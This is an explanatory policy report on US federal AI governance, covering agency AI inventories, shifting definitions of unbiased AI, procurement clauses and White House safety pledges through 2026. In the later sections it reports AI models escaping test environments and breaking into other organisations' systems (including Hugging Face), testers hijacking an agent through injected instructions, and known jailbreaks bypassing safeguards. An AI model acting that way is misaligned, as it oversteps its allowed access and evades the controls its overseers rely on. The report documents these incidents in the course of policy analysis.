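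Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records-management system. These decisions may well have been correct, since office software seldom determines anyone's rights. But the timing raises suspicion, because the reclassified systems no longer had to meet the requirements. Energy was also one of the few agencies with a waiver, which oddly covered a document-search tool that the department did not class as high-impact.

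The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. A partial shutdown had limited work at Homeland Security for more than 50 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had little sympathy for late agencies, because they had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

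Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had compiled most of these entries before the April deadline, so the figure shows how much work remained, and some agencies have since added the missing information. A completed field is also weak evidence that an agency tested a system well, because the agency writes the entry itself.

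### Homeland Security's changing inventory

DHS had many of the uses with the most serious consequences for individuals. In January 2026 it listed 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact and then exempted, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app since May 2025 without a completed impact assessment or an appeal process, though this did not yet breach the new deadline.

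One of the exempted uses was a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants to help officers find people. DHS reasoned that the tool only produced addresses, and that these were not a principal basis for any decision. An officer decides whether to act on an address, but a wrong one could still send agents to the wrong home.

DHS updated its inventory in July, three months late. It had filled in most of the safeguard entries for high-impact uses. ICE had retired two of its most contentious tools, one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond and one that screened job applicants' CVs. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that some safeguard entries had vanished. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its entries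 on testing and oversight. ICE relabelled its licence-plate reader as a pilot, although it had put the tool into operation in September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet OMB's conditions, so this change too could free the agency from duties without changing how it uses the tool.

### Who decides what counts as a principal basis

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, interpreted the exemption broadly in its advice to agencies. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM nevertheless advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM wanted to reassure "overly cautious" agencies, and argued that using AI alongside human judgment improves hiring.

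OMB's memorandum states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. OPM tried to address this by distinguishing oversight from independent review. It argued that if an official examines the underlying data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. This argument is coherent for one difficult case that an official studies closely, but less convincing when software summarises and recommends hundreds of candidates, because the official may never look closely at those the software ranks low. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

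Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which she considers much easier to determine. Her test would cover many more systems, including some that make little difference to the result. It also departs from both administrations' rules, since M-24-10 already used the words "principal basis".

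Auditors have begun to challenge how agencies classify their AI systems. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration examined an AI pilot for finding fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its AI inventory, and managers said it was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services. The agency had also not convened its AI governance board or finished its AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

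GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy problems that experts had identified in the use of AI. Agencies may therefore follow the guidance and still expose sensitive data.

OPM's exemption also depends on officials having time for an independent review. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

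## How the US government changed its definition of fair and unbiased AI

In April 2025 OMB stopped requiring agencies to compare an AI system's results across demographic groups, and over the next eight months the White House redefined "unbiased AI." The Biden and Trump administrations both said they were promoting trustworthy AI. Officials under Biden mainly called a system biased if it produced worse results for people in a protected group, whereas Trump's purchasing rules treat a language model as biased if its developer has built political judgments into its answers.

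### Algorithmic discrimination and disparate impact

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights sets out the older meaning in its chapter on fairness, *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*. It defines algorithmic discrimination to include "unjustified different treatment or impacts" based on race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The word "impacts" extends the definition to unintended harm, while "unjustified" excludes disparities that have a good reason.

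The White House science office wanted developers to test for disparities before and after release, using several measures. An organisation that found a disparity was to document it and justify any continued use of the system. The office also advised comparing several models and choosing the one with the least adverse impact. It acknowledged that its expectations went beyond existing law. One of its examples was a hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

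*President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces the idea of disparate impact to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. The company had required diplomas and test scores that kept out many more Black workers than white ones, without showing that these requirements were related to the jobs. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

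A Title VII case of this kind has up to three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that would do less harm.

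For the first step, federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from guidelines they adopted in 1978. Under it, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

### A hiring tool under three tests

Suppose a hiring tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and passes 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The women's selection rate of 35% is 0.70 times the men's rate of 50%, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.80. The tool would have had to pass at least 80 women to meet the rule.

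The ratio is only a first indication because it doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the tool had passed 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, a gap of 30 or more would occur well under one time in 100 if the tool were equally likely to pass men and women.

| Test | What it examines | How the tool fares |
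|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The gap in selection rates, the employer's reasons and the alternatives | Falls below the four-fifths threshold, so the employer probably has to justify it |
| Intent | Whether the employer treated women differently because of their sex | Passes unless there is evidence beyond the gap, such as the use of sex as an input |
| Federal rules on language models since 2025 | Whether a model that an agency buys is truthful and politically neutral | The ratio is irrelevant, and the rules may not apply at all if the tool is not a language model |

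The employer could still win the disparate-impact case by showing that the tool predicts job performance well and that no alternative would do so equally well with less harm. The test of intent is harder to apply to software. The tool in the Blueprint's example lowered scores because of a word closely tied to sex, though perhaps nobody designed it to penalise women. A court would have to decide whether an employer that knew this and kept using the tool had intended the result.

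An employer also cannot add points to women's scores, because Title VII has prohibited adjusting test scores by race or sex since 1991. The employer can instead look for different screening criteria, which is close to what the Blueprint recommended.

### The order against disparate-impact liability

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order does not mention AI, but it affects software that screens job applicants, tenants and borrowers because such software often produces unequal results that no one intended.

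In the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". He wrote that the threat of disparate-impact lawsuits all but forces employers to consider race and balance their workforces, and that it keeps people out of jobs that suit them by discouraging useful hiring tests. He also considered the disparate-impact doctrine unconstitutional. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), presented the order as restoring the promise of the civil rights movement.

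The argument about incentives has some merit. The employer in the example could reach the four-fifths threshold by passing ten more women without checking whether they were qualified. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but in the same decision it warned against pressure towards quotas. Trump overstated the burden on employers, however, when he wrote that differences in outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. The difference has to be statistically significant, and Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that employers are not liable if business necessity justifies the policy.

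Trump could not repeal the statutes, so he told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing them to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. He gave the attorney general and other officials 45 days to review pending cases and gave agencies 90 days to review existing court orders and settlements. He also told the attorney general to start removing disparate-impact provisions from regulations on federally funded programmes, which led the Justice Department to delete such provisions in December 2025.

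The National Association of Scholars' *Trump Administration Ends Federal Disparate-Impact Theory Use* welcomed the order, saying it could matter far more than the cancellation of diversity programmes. In its view, the cancellation had only reversed the abuses of recent years. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* argued that Trump had fundamentally misunderstood the law. It objected that he was pushing agencies to drop cases and to ask courts to lift protections they had already won.

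### Order 14319: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Three months later, on July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, directing agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

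The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

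Trump's broad definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Under NIST's framework, however, developers should look for systemic bias. A vendor that follows both documents therefore has to judge when a concept is helping to find errors and when it has become an ideology.

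The neutrality principle allows developers to encode a political judgment only if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. Trump also told OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), specifications or test results. A vendor can therefore meet part of the principle by disclosing this information, without making the model neutral.

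### What OMB asks vendors to disclose

OMB issued its implementing memorandum, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. OMB repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". It applied them to every language model an agency buys, for any use except in national security systems. Agencies do not have to apply the memorandum to models under free open-source licences or to AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration.

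Agencies have to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", although two of the order's three examples concerned images. OMB also recognised that some principles matter more than others depending on the use, noting that neutrality is less relevant than truthfulness for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Every vendor has to provide four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
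- a summary of the model, the system or its data, usually covering training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if the use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model. It can request the system prompt, a description of what the content filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and details of any training outside the United States. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with foreign regulation, which could include the EU's AI Act. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights. OMB does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, so the purchasing agency may be the only one to see them.

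OMB told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. OMB set no numerical limit on slanted answers. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

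The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the result mainly as a set of disclosure duties. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. Agencies must revise those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend them.

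### How the contract terms changed during 2026

GSA's contract clause was the most closely watched because many agencies buy through GSA. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), also barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA dropped that provision in June but made the neutrality duty stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

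| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure both | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" | The ban on partisan judgments is gone |
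| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must disclose them if it penalises a vendor for bias | It may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage of the contract's value | At most 25% of the affected order |

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time and gives vendors seven days to report a change that materially increases biased output. The clause took effect on October 19. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to include the clause in its large standing contracts in November and begin a formal rulemaking later.

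It is doubtful whether "reasonable efforts" satisfy Order 14319, which calls for contract terms requiring the model itself to comply with both principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But Trump had also told OMB to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive, and agencies can add their own terms.

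The Energy Department did so in May, in a letter to its contracting officers. Its clause defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. If the department finds a material failure, it can send the vendor a written notice with a deadline for fixing it. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract.

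Unlike OMB, the Energy Department explicitly requires vendors to test for demographic as well as ideological bias. It also includes fairness in its definition of trustworthy AI and tells its offices to assess civil-rights implications before buying. The department could therefore question the vendor of the hiring tool in the example about the tool's selection rates, under a clause named after the new principles. The difference from OMB shows how much discretion agencies have. The clause does not apply to the contractors that run the department's laboratories.

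The Pentagon issued its templates on October 20, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the language to the purchase and its risks. By late 2026, these documents had changed what vendors had to promise, but neither they nor FedScoop's reporting on the GSA clause mentions a vendor losing a contract for ideological bias.

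### The dispute over truth and neutrality

Supporters of the new principles argue that developers distorted facts to achieve social aims, and that policies against unequal outcomes encouraged this. The image example is real. Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people in February 2024, and admitted that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that was plainly wrong. The administration made a similar argument in December 2025, when it said Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

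The statistical reasoning behind this is sound if the model measures the right thing. When two groups differ in the quality a model predicts, even an accurate model will select them at different rates, and equalising the rates will make it less accurate. But the Blueprint describes a health-care algorithm that measured the wrong thing. It used past spending to predict which patients needed help, and it gave Black patients lower scores than white patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions because less money had been spent on their care. Researchers reduced this disparity by predicting health more directly, which also made the scores more accurate measures of need.

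Google's own product decisions are a more likely cause of Gemini's pictures than federal fairness rules. The Blueprint was non-binding and did not recommend that image generators show diverse Vikings.

Trump's order applies to federal purchases, so it avoids one common objection to government control of speech. It also warns against regulating models in the private market. A government can reasonably refuse to buy a model that gives its staff distorted answers, just as it can reject inaccurate maps. Critics reply that developers often sell the same model to everyone, so a condition in a federal contract can change what the public reads. Trump's remarks at the signing lend some support to this concern. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he encouraged all American companies to join the government in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in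 our technology".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other advocacy groups asked GSA in August to remove the principles from its clause. They called the principles technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, and pointed out that officials would judge compliance using their own benchmarks, EPIC (2026) reports. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the four groups, agreed that the government should test models for bias, but told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of the four, thought the final clause left less opportunity for political pressure, but still some.

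The two principles can also conflict. Read literally, the Energy Department's wording would stop a model from disfavouring any viewpoint, including the view that the moon landings were faked, which a truthful model has to disfavour. An official would presumably put truth first in that case, but the choice is harder when people disagree about which facts are settled.

### Whether anyone can measure political neutrality

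OMB suggests testing models with pairs of prompts that make matching requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One of its Claude models graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and detailed. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.1 as even-handed in 95% of cases, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it designed and graded the test itself, although it released the test and scored two competitors' models above its own.

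In October 2025, OpenAI used a different test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It graded each answer for faults such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed any sign of political bias. These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because the companies counted different things.

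In a study published in 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a slant, and answers seemed more neutral when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. This is some of the best evidence for the administration's complaint, but it measures perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one side.

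Simple questionnaires are less reliable. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues examined the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements that researchers had often used to measure models' political leanings. Models' answers changed depending on how the researchers forced them to choose, and changed again when they could respond freely. A score from such a test may therefore reflect the format more than the model.

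Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality is impossible, but that developers can approximate it, for example by presenting several reasonable views. The experiments fit this conclusion, since researchers can measure whether a model treats two matching requests alike or whether users see a slant, but someone has to choose among these measures, as Amsterdam had to choose among measures of fairness. An agency could specify a test and a passing score in a contract. OMB did not require this, and GSA kept the right to choose its own benchmarks, so a vendor may not know in advance what it has to pass.

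### Who can still enforce the discrimination laws

Federal anti-discrimination laws apply to decisions made with AI just as they do to other decisions. Trump's orders changed what federal agencies pursue, but most of these laws also let the people affected sue.

| Statute | Where it applies | Who can sue over unequal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Applicants and workers, after filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC); federal agencies |
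| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers aged 40 and over | Workers; courts disagree about job applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Renting, buying and financing homes | Tenants and buyers; federal agencies |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending | Borrowers, though less securely because the act does not expressly mention effects |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes that receive federal money | Only federal agencies, and only under regulations that prohibit unequal effects |

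The change matters most under Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, so when the Justice Department deleted its rules on discriminatory effects, nobody outside the government could enforce them instead. A patient who suspects that a federally funded hospital's algorithm disadvantages her group may therefore have no claim under Title VI unless she can prove intent.

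Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, but they now have to do it without the EEOC, which the Associated Press reported in September 2025 was closing its pending disparate-impact charges. A rejected applicant seldom knows how many men and women a hiring tool passed, whereas the EEOC can demand the records. States can partly replace federal enforcement, since many have similar laws that their officials or residents can enforce, but Trump has told the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge those laws.

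A private lawsuit against the software company Workday shows why the legal test matters. Derek Mobley had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and in 2023 he sued the company for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. In May 2025, a few weeks after Trump's order, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

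## AI companies' pledges to the White House, 2023–2026

Government purchasing rules affect only companies that want to sell to the government. Both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have relied heavily on company pledges, also called voluntary commitments, to influence how AI companies build and test models for everyone else. Seven companies made eight pledges to Biden in July 2023. Six companies made a shorter set to Trump in September 2026, after a summer in which AI models repeatedly got into computer systems they were not supposed to access.

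### The eight commitments of 2023

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. On July 21, 2023, they promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts try to make a model do harm before its release (known as red-teaming), covering biological, chemical and cyber risks as well as bias
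2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders
4. encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bounties
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate
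7. prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer

This list includes fairness, transparency and robustness, although the White House called its three principles safety, security and trust. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as steps companies could take immediately while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". Apple joined in July 2024.

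The July promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover a new model slightly weaker than a rival's best. Several of the companies that signed in September had no model near the frontier, and for them the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 did not cancel the promises, because only the companies could withdraw them. But the Biden officials who had promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities had left office.

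### What the companies could show for their promises

The most thorough check on these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the other 117.

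The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | Companies have a commercial reason to do this anyway |
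| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | All belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the institute |
| Red-team for every risk the commitment names | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic documented such tests |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Google and Inflection showed that these teams had real authority |
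| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic mentioned one in its security standard |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | No company published sufficient evidence |

Companies scored best on watermarking and related methods, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images and received full marks for having nothing to label. Without those 32 points, the share of all indicators that companies met would fall from about 53% to 50%.

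The lowest average was for protecting model weights, at 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports average 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to hide details of their security from thieves, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. The second-lowest average, 34% for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, is stronger evidence of neglect, because a company that offers a bounty should want to publicise it to attract reports.

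Wang and colleagues stress that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A low score on the others can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

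The vague wording caused much of the disagreement between the two scorers. It is hard to say when a company has "advanced privacy", and the White House never specified what evidence would be enough. The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise and fit each company's role in the industry, and that companies publish what they have done, for instance in a report after six months. They found that a 2024 set of White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent already met some of these recommendations.

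An earlier check, by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review for the first anniversary of the commitments, relied on the companies' own accounts. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Her findings broadly match the later scores.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

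In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute that was more concrete than a pledge. They agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to do joint safety research. The Commerce Department had announced the institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. Its staff were to work out how to measure the capabilities and risks of advanced models, but they had no power to require anyone to provide a model.

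The institute and its British counterpart published their first joint test under these arrangements that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known methods of bypassing the model's built-in safeguards worked in most cases, though a finished product can have protections that the model alone lacks. Anthropic had already released the model in October, which the institute could not have prevented.

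The institute outlasted Biden's AI order, but the new administration soon changed the institute's priorities. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions for its outside research partners dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and made reducing ideological bias a priority.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to serve as the industry's main contact in government, focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, look for security problems in foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

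The testing continued, and in September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. The testers combined these with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, and could then take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That month CAISI also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

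The first of these results is some of the clearest evidence that a voluntary arrangement made a product safer. It helped that both sides wanted the flaw fixed, since it could expose OpenAI's customers. The result doesn't show what would happen if testers found a danger that was expensive to remove, or if they wanted a company to postpone a profitable release.

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. This gave the office agreements with more companies than it ever had under Biden, even though Trump's officials had renamed it partly to distance it from regulation.

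### The order of June 2, 2026

By then the White House was preparing an executive order on testing models before release. It cancelled a signing planned for May 21, and Trump signed the order on June 2. The order asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, a shorter period than earlier drafts had requested. The order also rules out licensing, so companies do not need the government's permission to release a model even if the testers find something alarming.

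This was a considerable change for an administration that had begun by cancelling Biden's requirement that companies report large training runs. In one respect Trump's request is more intrusive, because it lets officials run their own tests instead of reading a company's results. But unlike Biden's requirement, Trump's request is not legally binding.

A defender of the administration could argue that it hardly reversed course. Trump's officials had objected more to compulsion than to testing, and their Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for government tests of frontier models for threats to national security. On this view, the order of June 2026 gave that policy a timetable, and the ban on licensing preserved the principle that companies decide. The argument is reasonable, but the administration would still have no answer if the company most in need of testing refused.

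A one-month review is a long delay for a company whose rivals may release a better model in the meantime, yet it can be short for testers. They can try known tricks against a model's safeguards within days, but they need longer to recruit specialists and find out whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

A review before release also comes too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the internet, as reported in Deutscher (2026), *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

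Officials wrote a voluntary framework to put the order into practice. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents. If the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed them or what happens when the testers and the company disagree.

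There is little public evidence of how the framework has worked. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 because of safety concerns, a result that testing before release should sometimes produce. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the halt as part of the company's own effort to pace its progress, so it is not evidence that the government's review was effective.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

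By September, the Hugging Face break-in was one of several such incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta had disclosed an incident too. Some developers had called for a slower pace. The administration also faced opposition from voters in both parties who objected to AI companies building data centres near their homes.

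On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. Trump then published an agreement he had signed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The agreement has one page of text and one of signatures. Zuckerberg said the business leaders had drafted its list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

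The agreement is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the promises apply to the frontier models that companies are training and selling now. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced Trump's order on government terminology the same day, and Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law.

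The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
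3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company solves the problems.

Suppose a company is testing how well a model finds security holes, and the model escapes from the test environment onto the internet. Under the first layer, monitoring software should detect the connection and cut it off. The internal team should have checked beforehand that this would work, and should now confirm that engineers have closed the gap. The auditor might examine the records and try to reproduce the escape. If managers decide a proper repair would take too long, the directors should overrule them. If the directors side with the managers, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to intervene.

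Companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a committee of independent directors. But for companies listed on American stock exchanges, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires such a committee, accounting standards define what a correct figure is, and a public oversight board inspects the audit firms. AI auditors have much less guidance. The start-up AIUC published a standard for AI safety audits in 2025 with advice from several AI companies, and the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same controls are good enough.

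Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no penalty for breaking it. He expected companies to police each other because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

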